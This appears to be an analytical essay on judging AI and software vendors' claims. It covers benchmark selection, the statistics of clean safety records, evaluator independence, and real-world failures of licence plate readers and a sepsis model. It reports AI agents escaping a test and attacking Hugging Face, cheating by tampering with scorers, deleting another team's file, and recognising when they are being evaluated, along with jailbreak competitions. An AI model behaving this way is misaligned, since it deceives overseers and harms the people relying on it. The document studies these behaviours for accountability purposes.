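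The average effect was 0.31 across all the trials in the FDA's data but 0.41 in the journals, and the difference has two causes. In the FDA's data, the trials that reached a journal had an average effect of 0.37 and the others had 0.15, so leaving out the unpublished trials raised the apparent effect from 0.31 to 0.37. The rest of the rise came from how the journals presented the trials they did publish. In 11 articles, the planned main result was not statistically significant, and the article highlighted a more favourable one. An AI developer would be doing the equivalent if it published every benchmark it ran but chose the metric after seeing the scores.

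The inflation varied from 11% to 69% between drugs, so a reader who cut every published effect by the same percentage would have corrected some too much and others too little. An update under the same title, *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, also found uneven inflation among four newer drugs. The published effect of vilazodone was 0.28, against 0.16 in the FDA's files, while for levomilnacipran and vortioxetine the two figures were almost identical. *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials* covered eight drugs, and all the unpublished trials tested just two of them. The average effect in the unpublished trials was 0.23, compared with 0.47 in the published ones.

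These percentages do not apply to AI. A drug trial takes months and involves hundreds of patients, while a developer can repeat a benchmark overnight, which makes it easier to select favorable results. But anyone with access to the model can often repeat the benchmark too, whereas a doctor cannot repeat a trial. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit their results or journals had rejected them, so even a large distortion does not prove that a seller intended it. Their method of comparing published results with a fuller record does apply to AI. They could detect the inflation because the FDA's files listed the trials before anyone knew the results, but AI developers have no general duty to register a benchmark run before they start it.

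### Whether reputation keeps sellers honest

The main objection to all this suspicion is that sellers want to stay in business. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, gave the classic version of the argument. As Rasmusen (1989), in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs*, summarises it, sellers keep quality high when they expect future prices to exceed their costs, because cheating would put those future profits at risk. Applied to benchmarks, honesty pays if

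(chance of exposure) × (future profit lost if exposed) > (profit gained from the misleading score).

Misleading results are more likely to be exposed when re-testing is easy. GardenBench, a set of everyday tasks on which Cummins-Mburu and colleagues test leading models daily, costs less than $50 per complete run. In the Llama 4 affair, outsiders noticed the problem within days, and LeCun said that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*.

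But this protection is uneven. It works best when a company sells a different version from the one it tested, because the gap in scores can be large and anyone with the released model can find it. A small gain from choosing the best run is much harder to detect. With a one-in-nine chance of detecting a 2-point inflation on GPQA Diamond, the loss from exposure would have to be at least nine times the gain to deter a developer. That loss would probably be small, since customers who like a model are unlikely to abandon it over 2 points. When a developer leaves out weak benchmarks, re-running the published ones doesn't reveal the omission.

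When an outsider gets a lower score than the published one, the developer can also plausibly say that the model has changed since release. In two weeks of daily GardenBench tests in August 2026, accuracy varied enough that the three best models often swapped places. A lower score a month after launch may mean that the developer's claim was inflated, that the model has changed, or that the outsider tested it on an unlucky day.

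In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) see Llama 4 and OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath as signs that powerful companies use benchmarks for their own ends. They concede that widespread intentional misconduct is hard, perhaps impossible, to prove. Selection inflates scores whether a company plans it or habitually reports its best result, so a buyer does not have to prove misconduct.

One of the premises of Grossman's argument that is missing here is that buyers know the seller has the result. Buyers can supply it by asking a developer whether it has run a particular test on the version for sale, and how many times. A launch post may leave out a score because the developer never ran the test. A refusal to answer a direct question is less likely to have an innocent explanation, and a false answer in writing is even less likely to have one.

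## Why safety claims need a different discount

Developers want high scores on capability benchmarks, so they have good reason to test their models hard. On many safety tests they want low scores, meaning few dangerous answers or broken rules. A test run with little effort also produces low scores, so anyone reading a safety claim has to ask how hard the developer looked for failures.

### When a weak test helps the seller

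Elicitation, the work of getting a model's best performance, can greatly change a score, as gpt-oss-120b's scores of 26% and 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified suggest. OpenAI published the higher score and had a commercial reason to find the better set-up. Suppose both scores came from a test of a dangerous skill, and OpenAI had promised extra safeguards for any model scoring above 50%. With the weaker set-up, OpenAI would not have had to add the safeguards, and it would have had no commercial reason to look for a stronger set-up.

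*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that these evaluations give only a lower bound on what a model can do, because people outside the test may find approaches the evaluators did not try. A developer's score on a test of dangerous capabilities is therefore the least that a determined user might get out of the model, whereas its score on ordinary capabilities is usually close to the most a buyer can expect. Safeguards also look stronger when the people attacking them are unskilled, and agents look better behaved when a test rarely gives them a chance to misbehave.

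Skill at attacking software worries regulators but attracts security firms, so a developer has mixed incentives when it reports a score like GPT-6 Astra's on ExploitGym. The Astra system card also includes one correction that goes against OpenAI's interest. In some tests of dangerous capability, OpenAI counted the model's refusals as successes, which gives a deliberately high estimate. This corrects for refusals, but not for a poor harness or too few attempts.

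### What a clean record can rule out

Many safety results are absences: the testers looked for a failure and did not see one. If a system fails in a share *p* of cases, the probability that *n* independent trials all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

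The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate still possible | Failures that would mean in 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 300 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit from 1.0% to only 1.6%, so a zero is less special than it looks.

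In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model exceeds its authorised scope when given a difficult or impossible task. When it launched GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that Astra did so in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards. If the test had 50 cases, Astra's true rate could still be 5.8%. That would be a large improvement on Sol, but a company deciding whether to let Astra work unattended needs to know the rate itself. OpenAI's safety overview for Astra also makes comparative claims, such as that Astra "responds more safely than GPT‑5.6 Sol", which don't tell a buyer how often either model fails.

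The number of trials can overstate the evidence. If testers run 10 scenarios 30 times each, and the scenario alone decides whether the system fails, the 300 runs amount to only 10 independent trials. Even if none of them fails, the true failure rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. The grader can also miss failures. If it catches only a share *s* of them, the upper limit becomes roughly 3/(*s* × *n*), where *n* is the number of independent trials, so a grader that catches half doubles the limit. The UK's AI Security Institute uses a language model to look for cheating in its test logs, and it describes the resulting rates as lower-bound estimates because the model can miss cases.

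The formula assumes that each trial is drawn independently from the same mix of situations, so it fails when people adapt. Testers learn from each attempt, and so do users who want something the system should refuse. In a month-long competition run by the security start-up Gray Swan and UK AISI, the public made 1.8 million attempts to make 22 models break their rules (Gray Swan, 2025). About 62,000 attempts (3.4%) succeeded, and The Decoder reported that every model failed at least once. Whether the 3.4% rate or the failure of every model matters more depends on who will use the system.

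Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives more recent figures from the company's competitions, where success was spread unevenly. Participants made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. In fact, only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants ever succeeded, and they averaged 133 successes each. Many of the others may have given up early, but skill and learning clearly mattered.

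In the November 2026 competition, attacks on the most resistant model succeeded in 0.3% of attempts. At that rate, a person who tried 1,000 times would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, even if they learned nothing from earlier attempts. The rate per attempt deserves some weight when a company's own staff are the only users, but a company that opens a chatbot to the public should assume that somebody will keep trying.

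### Models that recognise a test

A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety if the model can tell a test from real work. Nolan (2025), in *I think you’re testing me*, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often could, according to Anthropic's own system card. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that the evaluation organisation Apollo Research found signs of test recognition in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. OpenAI's system card for the later GPT-6.2 Astra reports more such signs, according to extracts that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz published in November 2026.

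When a model recognises that it is being tested, there is less reason to expect the same behaviour in use, although recognition does not prove that the model behaves better under test. The cautious approach is to discard the trials in which the model recognised the test. If that happened in 41% of 300 clean trials, 177 remain, and the possible failure rate rises from 1.0% to 1.7%. This small increase generously assumes that the remaining trials resemble real work and that the model never recognises a test without writing so in its reasoning. If it recognised every test, the trials would be evidence only of how it behaves when it knows it is being tested.

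OpenAI conceded part of this six days after launching Astra. It added to the system card that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", and that readers should consider the findings on test recognition alongside the results. It also clarified which tests it had built after training the model. This matters because good behaviour in situations that resemble the training is weaker evidence of how the model will behave in unfamiliar ones.

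*Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use test results to decide when to release a model and which safeguards it needs, so unreliable results affect more than a single purchase. A buyer can ask the developer for separate failure rates for samples with and without signs that the model recognized it was being tested. If the two rates are similar, the test deserves more trust.

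### What a safety report should contain

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Twenty-three experts from government, companies, universities and civil society advised on it. The standard has six parts, and the last column of the table shows how a reader can use each.

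| Part of the standard | What a report should state, for example | Use to a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | Which result would show a dangerous capability, and which would rule one out | Prevents the developer from deciding what a score means after seeing it |
| Test and grading | Number of questions, how graders marked them and how well graders agreed | Gives the *n* for the calculation above |
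| Elicitation | Exact model version, active safeguards, prompts and tools | Separates a model that can't do something from one that refused or had a poor set-up |
| Performance | Average and highest scores, number of runs, uncertainty | Shows how much the result depends on luck |
| Baseline | How people did on the same test, and who they were | Gives meaning to claims such as "above human average" |
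| Interpretation | What would overturn the conclusion, time for review before release, disagreements | Shows whether the test could have changed the decision |

Reporting the best of several runs can make a model look more capable than it usually is. In a test for dangerous capabilities, however, a cautious reader wants the highest score, because an average can obscure a run in which the model completed the dangerous task.

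Published reports do poorly against this list. McCaslin and colleagues describe little consistency between them and frequent gaps in basic method, though they argue mainly from examples and earlier research. In its o3 report, OpenAI used a version of ProtocolQA, a published biology test, that it had changed from multiple-choice to open questions. The change probably made the test more realistic, but readers need to know exactly what changed to compare scores. Anthropic described its own controlled trial of how much Claude 4 helped people plan the acquisition of biological weapons. The trial is valuable evidence, but outsiders need the method to judge it. Only 4 of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index published risk evaluations at launch, so the rest had none to assess at that point.

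Secrecy is sometimes justified, because details of a weapons test could help people who would misuse them. In such cases, McCaslin and colleagues want developers to give the details to an independent body and include its statement in the report. They stress that their standard covers only the reporting, not the quality of the test.

Few buyers need to know how much a model could help someone make weapons. But the standard's questions about versions, safeguards and the number of runs also apply to a test of whether an agent makes unauthorised payments.

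### A common test for cheating

Even with better reports, each developer would still be running its own tests. Gray Swan's tracker, launched on 1 December 2026, runs the same tests on models from many companies. Its reward-hacking benchmark covers 20 models and measures how often an agent cheats on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five repeats of each variant.

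| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The difference between the top and bottom of this table is too large to be due to chance. Neighbouring models are harder to tell apart, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The maker's name is a poor guide, because Google has both one of the better models and the worst.

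Each figure is the average of the 25 scenario rates, so it doesn't show where the cheating happens. An agent that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, about the same as Opus 5.5. If that scenario resembled the buyer's work, the average would greatly understate the buyer's risk. Gray Swan publishes the results for each environment, so a buyer can check the ones closest to its own use.

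According to Faisal, cheating on this benchmark includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. One agent, asked to free space in a shared store of software files, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. The definition leaves out much that a customer would mind, such as careless work or an honest but wrong answer. An agent that gave up at the first obstacle would have a cheating rate of 0%, so a buyer should also check the share of tasks the agent completed.

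Other testers' rates use different definitions and denominators. UK AISI counted attempts to go beyond a task's scope or break its explicit rules in cybersecurity tests. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, lists rates from 7.8% to 14.1% for five OpenAI and Anthropic models, the highest being 67 of 475 runs. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of passes. The models passed 41.5% of all runs, but only 26.1% without cheating, so cheated passes made up 15.4% of all runs, which is much closer to UK AISI's figures. The paper also reports that NIST, the American standards agency, earlier found cheating in 0.3% of logs. NIST presents its figures as what its tool detected, not as absolute rates.

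Instructions also affect how often models cheat. In Kouremetis's experiment, the strictest warning against cheating reduced the overall rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, though it raised the rate for four models. A buyer's instructions may therefore produce a different rate from the tracker's.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) makes the case for caring about small offences in a headline quotation. Anthropic research cited by Faisal gives this some support, as models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. But that research does not establish that a model with a cheating rate of 4% is more dangerous in a hospital than one with a rate of 1%. Models that recognise tests make the comparison harder still. GPT-6.2 Astra has the best score on the tracker, but it also shows more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it is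 being tested. Nobody has shown that this improved its score, but the score alone cannot rule it out.

Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, offers comparisons between versions of a model and with rivals' models. One of the benchmarks it sells and the public tracker both cover indirect prompt injection, meaning hostile instructions hidden in material an agent reads. A paying developer could practise on a similar test before release and improve its public score without any favouritism by Gray Swan.

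Gray Swan has other ties to the developers whose models it tests. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, and OpenAI's models take the first four places on the cheating test. Gray Swan is also developing 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose model is on the tracker. None of this is evidence that anyone adjusted a result, and Nvidia's model did very badly on prompt injection. But Gray Swan keeps its test questions private to stop them from entering training data, so outsiders have to take its scenarios and grading largely on trust.

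### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

A developer can influence an evaluator by paying it, but also by choosing it, limiting its access or controlling what it publishes. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and employs two of the STREAM authors, has published rules on most of these points. It sometimes asks companies to cover its costs, but it discloses the funding and never lets payment depend on the result. It requests versions of the model without safety filters and says in its report if its access was insufficient. Developers may point out confidential business information before publication, but they cannot remove unfavourable findings.

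These are SecureBio's own promises, and it still needs the developer to give it access. Apollo Research (2026) notes that companies provide access before release voluntarily. An article in Tech Policy Press adds that organisations without a relationship with the developers often don't get full access. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluators, and that company policies often discouraged their work. So an evaluator that takes no money may still hesitate to publish a harsh report if it hopes to be invited to test the next model.

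When a launch post mentions independent testing, a buyer should look for the evaluator's own report. The developer's summary may be accurate, but the developer chose what to include. A report that states the evaluator's access, funding and right to publish is stronger evidence. If the evaluator discloses that its access was too limited, the buyer at least knows that a clean result is weak evidence of safety.

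### Proposals for independent audits

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (September 2026) proposes to take the choice of evaluator away from developers. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. The proposal says that safety claims "still rely entirely" on tests by companies or by vendors they select. This was already an overstatement when it was published, since outsiders can test any released model, but it describes most pre-release testing fairly well.

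If auditors were assigned neutrally, they would no longer have to please a developer to get their next job. The weakness is that joining is optional, so a company that expects a bad audit can stay out. Buyers could treat its absence as a bad sign only if most of its rivals had joined, just as a missing benchmark score is a bad sign only if most rivals report theirs.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body, funded by the leading developers, that would test models they volunteer up to thirty days before release. Tech Policy Press published the objection that this puts the measurement inside the institutions being measured. A pooled fund with an independent manager, recommended in another article there, would more clearly separate the money from the choice of assessor.

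*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors should not only test finished models but also see non-public information and examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. The lead author, Miles Brundage, runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit. In Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), he also discusses the "Volkswagen problem" of designing evaluations that a company cannot cheat. The name refers to the carmaker's manipulation of emissions tests.

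*Frontier AI Auditing* sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels according to how much confidence their findings deserve. According to The Decoder, level 1 roughly matches today's limited outside testing with restricted access, while level 4 would be rigorous enough to support a treaty. The paper recommends level 1 as a baseline for advanced AI in general. A buyer who hears that a developer has passed an audit should ask which level it was, because level 1 adds little to what some developers already do.

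AVERI does not intend to sell audits itself. According to Fortune (2026), AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work. Its donors include employees of AI companies and the AI Underwriting Company, whose name suggests a commercial interest in reliable audits.

One objection to such schemes is their cost, which supporters say governments and philanthropists could share. Public money would make evaluators less dependent on developers but more exposed to politics, a danger the Federation of American Scientists itself sees for federal agencies. Secrecy is a harder problem, because deep access exposes trade secrets and sometimes dangerous information, so the public may see only an auditor's conclusion. A buyer then has to trust the auditor instead of the developer, which is an improvement only if the auditor has less to gain from a good result.

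The Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, says that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and that the lack of technical standards makes their results hard to compare. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), however, evaluators, cybersecurity companies and large audit firms already have much of the expertise, but there is no system that requires and rewards its use. The commentary acknowledges that developers have most of the expertise on advanced AI safety. There are probably enough specialists to examine a few leading models thoroughly, but not every product a hospital or a town council might buy. For most products, then, buyers have only the developer's own tests, and the lack of an outside safety audit is no sign that the seller is hiding something.

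## Deployed systems measured against their vendors' claims

A buyer who has only the vendor's figures when signing a contract can check them later by counting what the system gets right and wrong in daily use. Published counts are often far worse than the advertised figure. Sometimes the vendor measured something other than what the buyer cares about, or the system was used on people or in conditions that the vendor's test did not include. In other cases the vendor had too little evidence for its claim, or the buyer used the system badly. The remedy depends on which of these happened. A better camera, for example, will not prevent false alarms caused by an outdated list of stolen cars.

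### Licence plate readers in Roseville

Flock Safety's cameras photograph passing vehicles. Its software reads the plates, compares them with a "hotlist" of plates linked to stolen cars, felony warrants and other serious crimes, and alerts the police when a plate seems to match. About 6,000 American communities use the company's cameras, according to TechSpot's *One California town found Flock's license plate cameras were wrong 71%* (2026).

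Police in Roseville, California, checked 1,427 alerts that Flock's license plate cameras issued in 2023 and 2024, and counted 416 as correct matches and 1,011, or 71%, as misreads. According to Carscoops (2026), which summarises records that Business Insider obtained, the cameras confused similar characters, took blurry pictures and missed some vehicles altogether. The software read a 9 as an 8 at least six times on one innocent driver's plate, so the 1,011 misreads involved fewer than 1,011 cars. In April 2025 a supervisor told Flock that 16 of the 17 plates flagged in the previous week were wrong, according to *Did Flock misread license plates in 71% of police alerts?*, a blog post by the public relations firm Red Banyan.

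Several headlines presented the 71% as an error rate for all plates. Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right* gives the share of correct readings as 29% in its title. But the police examined only the plates that triggered an alert. A correct reading of an ordinary car's plate doesn't trigger one, and neither do most misreadings, so Roseville's figure excludes nearly everything the cameras read.

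### What Flock's figures measure

Flock's own percentages describe several different things, and none of them is the share of alerts that are right.

| Flock's figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Over 98% | Passing vehicles whose plate the camera detects and records |
| Over 96% | Characters read correctly, as Red Banyan interprets "OCR accuracy" |
| Over 97% | Readings that name the right issuing state |
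| 93 in 100 | Passing plates that the camera "accurately" captures |
| 96% and 92% | Vehicles counted, and vehicles sorted into the right type |

The 96% in the last row comes from APH Networks' *Flock’s AI Cameras May Have Misread Over 70% of License Plates*. It is unrelated to reading plates but easy to confuse with the 96% for characters. The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026) includes the figure of 93 in 100. The institute is a law firm that represents residents suing San Jose and Norfolk over their camera networks.

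The figures of 96% accuracy per character and 93% per plate are hard to reconcile. If errors are independent, software that gets each character right 96% of the time reads a seven-character plate perfectly in only 0.96^7, or 75%, of cases. If errors instead cluster on a few bad images, both figures could be right only if each misread plate had about four wrong characters, because a 4% character error rate means an average of 0.28 wrong characters per plate, all of them on 7% of plates. The errors described in Roseville's records typically involve one wrong character. More likely, the two figures come from different conditions or count different things.

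Red Banyan notes that Flock has published no method or sample size, and that it describes the test conditions only as "optimal deployment conditions". IPVM, an independent tester of surveillance equipment, says Flock blocked it from buying cameras at full price and did not respond when asked about a joint test.

### How both figures can hold

A system that reads most plates correctly can still send mostly false alerts, because wanted cars are rare. The calculation below uses four inputs, all of them assumptions except the second, which is Flock's claim:

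- The cameras make 1,000,000 readings, of which 100 are of wanted cars.
- The software reads 93% of plates correctly.
- Of the plates it misreads, 0.33% happen to match a plate on the hotlist.
- The hotlist itself is correct.

The software then reads 93 of the 100 wanted cars correctly, which produces 93 true alerts. It misreads 7% of the other 999,900 plates, or 69,993, and 0.33% of those misreads produce an alert, which adds 231 false alerts. So 231 of the 324 alerts, or 71%, are false.

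In general, if *w* is the share of readings that are of wanted cars, *a* the share read correctly and *m* the share of misreadings that match the hotlist, the share of false alerts is

(1 − *w*)(1 − *a*)*m* / [(1 − *w*)(1 − *a*)*m* + *wa*].

The answer depends heavily on every input.

| Change to the assumptions | True alerts | False alerts | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 231 | 71% |
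| 99% of plates read correctly | 99 | 33 | 25% |
| 75% of plates read correctly | 75 | 825 | 92% |
| 1,000 wanted cars | 930 | 231 | 20% |
| 10 wanted cars | 9 | 231 | 96% |
| 0.1% of misreadings match the hotlist | 93 | 70 | 43% |

Inputs chosen to reproduce Roseville's 71% can show only that this figure is compatible with cameras that read 93% of plates correctly, not that the cameras there do so. Red Banyan reaches the same 71% from different inputs, 1,000 wanted cars per million and one false match for every 400 other readings. Those numbers would fit a system that misreads a quarter of all plates, if 1% of the misreadings matched the hotlist. Working out Flock's reading accuracy from Roseville's alerts would also require the total number of readings, the number of wanted cars among them and the chance that a misreading matches the hotlist.

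That last chance depends partly on how strictly the software compares plates. Schneier (2026), in *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras*, quotes Flock's explanation that police want an alert even when only some of the listed characters match, since a partial plate may be all they have. A car with the plate 34 10 DTM can therefore trigger an alert for 34 DTM. Loose matching finds more wanted cars but also raises more false alarms, regardless of camera quality.

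The share of false alerts determines how much checking a police force must do. Roseville's officers had to check 3.4 alerts for each correct one and dismissed about 1.4 misreads a day. That workload is manageable if somebody always checks. None of the misreads led to a stop or an arrest, because a dispatcher first compares the photograph with the listed plate and an officer must then confirm the plate on the car. California does not require this verification, though Jalopnik lists six states that do. In February 2026, officers in Sherwood, Arkansas, detained a couple at gunpoint after a Flock camera misread one digit. The couple's six-week-old baby was in the back of the car.

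### Flock's explanation

Flock told Business Insider that Roseville had asked for a "particularly unique deployment". The hardware was older, the cameras stood higher and further from the traffic than the company recommends, and they photographed only the backs of vehicles. The city says it chose the rear view to avoid recording faces.

The rear view is a weak excuse, since a Flock Safety flyer describes the company's readers as taking images of the rear. The City of Norfolk's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Support of Their Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), filed to defend the city's Flock cameras, also lists as an undisputed fact that the company designed its main model to photograph the backs of passing vehicles. Height and distance are more plausible causes. Norfolk's lawyers give the best range as 40 to 70 feet, across two lanes, so measuring the distances in Roseville would show how far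 its cameras depart from that.

Even if camera placement explains many of the errors, the city may not be to blame. According to Flock Safety's *A Guide to Benchmarking Fixed LPR Solutions* (2026), the company's subscription includes installation, maintenance, repairs and updates. Jalopnik reasonably asks why Flock did not replace or move cameras that performed so badly.

Roseville still uses the system. Its police department concedes that the misread rate "may be concerning" but says it applies only to automatic alerts, not to searches, in which officers look for a vehicle connected with a crime. Searches are the more common use. The 71% does not apply to them, but misreadings can still do harm, because a search for the correct number will miss a car that the software recorded under the wrong one.

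The wrong metric is thus the main cause of the gap in Roseville, and the cameras' placement and age probably widened it. Flock's guide sensibly recommends mounting rival cameras side by side and testing them by day, by night and in bad weather, but these tests measure how well each system captures and reads plates, not how many of its alerts are right.

### Correct readings of outdated lists in Los Angeles

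An automated license plate reader (ALPR) can lead police to the wrong person even when it reads the plate correctly. The LAPD Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) covers August and September 2025, when the department's cameras read about 210.6 million plates. In 161 cases, officers confirmed that the alert matched the plate, but the car was not stolen.

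Outdated hotlist entries help explain how this happens. A plate stays on the California Department of Justice's list until the agency that entered it removes it, and entries on the county sheriff's list do not expire automatically. If nobody updates the record after a stolen car is recovered, its owner can set off an alert by driving past a camera. The police department blamed delays by other jurisdictions and vehicle owners.

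News reports made two mistakes with these numbers. The Inspector General counted 161 alerts and did not say how many led to a stop, but 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* treats them as 161 people pulled over. Red Banyan reports that 161 of 498 alerts were false, about one in three, but the Inspector General gives no such total. The 498 is the sum of the 161 alerts and the 337 stolen vehicles that the police recovered, and it leaves out thousands of alerts on which officers recorded no action. The alerts covered 5,911 different plates, and 161 is 2.7% of that, but this is not a reliable error rate either, since nobody established whether most of those cars were still stolen.

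The alerts also came from cameras that another company, Axon, had installed inside police cars. The department let its Flock contract expire after the review, but the 161 cases resulted from poor record-keeping by public agencies. They don't show how well Flock's cameras read plates, and a buyer could not have discovered the problem from any vendor's accuracy figure.

The review allows a rough check on the Roseville calculation. The in-car cameras raised 50,183 alerts, or about 240 for every million plates read by all the department's cameras. The true rate for the in-car cameras must be higher, because the plate count also includes plates read by the other cameras. The example's figure of 324 alerts per million is therefore realistic.

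### The Epic sepsis model

The same arithmetic applies to hospital alarms. Epic, whose electronic record systems many American hospitals use, built a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection that doctors try to treat early. Epic has since revised the model, so the first version is mainly of historical interest, but researchers have studied it unusually well.

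Epic developed that version with records of about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. It told hospitals that the model had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model at the University of Michigan's hospital. An external validation measures a system on data from a site that had no part in building it. The researchers took 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, identified sepsis by standard clinical criteria, and used only the model's scores from before the sepsis began. The model's AUC was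 0.63.

They also examined what would happen if the hospital raised an alert at a score of 6, which was within the range Epic recommended. The table is derived from their published counts.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model would have missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Of its alerts, 88% would have been false, so doctors would have had to examine about eight patients for each one who developed sepsis. Many of the correct alerts would also have given doctors no new information, since only 183 were for patients who had not received antibiotics in time.

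The share of alerts that are false again depends on how common the condition is. Sepsis occurred in 6.6% of these stays. On a ward where it occurs in 2% of stays, a model with the same detection and false-alarm rates would produce alerts that are false about 96% of the time.

Much of the difference between 0.63 and Epic's figures probably comes from timing. When Wong and colleagues included scores from up to three hours after sepsis began, the AUC rose to 0.80, which is within Epic's range. By then, doctors have often noticed a problem and ordered tests or drugs, and those orders appear in the records the model uses. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in a larger set of Michigan patients. The AUC was 0.87 with scores from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 with only scores from before the patient met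 the criteria for sepsis, and about 0.5 with only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The model was good at recognising patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis, which is of little use as a warning.

Epic objected that the Michigan researchers had not accounted for the analysis and tuning a hospital should do before switching the model on. It also pointed to research at Prisma Health, a hospital group in South Carolina, that associated the model with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. The first point is fair for the alert threshold, which a hospital can adjust to trade missed cases for false alarms. But adjusting the threshold can't change the AUC, which summarises performance across all thresholds.

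In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The company changed its definition of when sepsis begins and recommended that hospitals train the new version on their own patients before using it. The figure of 0.63 therefore does not measure the revised model's performance. A hospital considering the revised model would need a new validation, preferably one that counts only scores from before treatment.

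Even the first version could help when a hospital used it well. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial with 598 patients in the emergency department of the MetroHealth system in Cleveland. For half the patients, the model's warnings went to doctors and a pharmacist. Those patients got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others, and spent more days alive and out of hospital over the following four weeks. The pharmacist may have mattered as much as the score, so the trial is evidence that the two helped together, not that the model was accurate.

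Two causes combined in Michigan. Epic's metric counted scores as successes even when they came too late to be useful, and the patients and the definition of sepsis differed from those in Epic's development data. The studies do not show how much each cause contributed.

### Accuracy claims before regulators

Regulators usually ask only whether a company had grounds for what it advertised, a narrower question than researchers ask. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found the tool 53% accurate on general-purpose text. The FTC said this was because the model had been trained only on academic writing, although Workado said it had used a wider range of material.

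Guessing would be right half the time on an evenly divided set of human and AI texts. When few of the texts a user checks are AI-written, far more than 47% of the tool's flags can be wrong. Suppose that 5% of the articles an editor receives are AI-written and that the tool is 53% accurate on both kinds. Of 100 articles, it would correctly flag 2.7 and wrongly flag 44.7, so 94% of its flags would be wrong. At the advertised 98% accuracy, 28% would still be wrong.

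The order, which became final in August 2025, forbids Workado from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence and requires it to keep that evidence and notify customers. Because the company settled, no court tested the 53% figure. According to the FTC, the tool failed because customers used it on different kinds of text from those it was built for, and Workado lacked evidence that it was as accurate on them.

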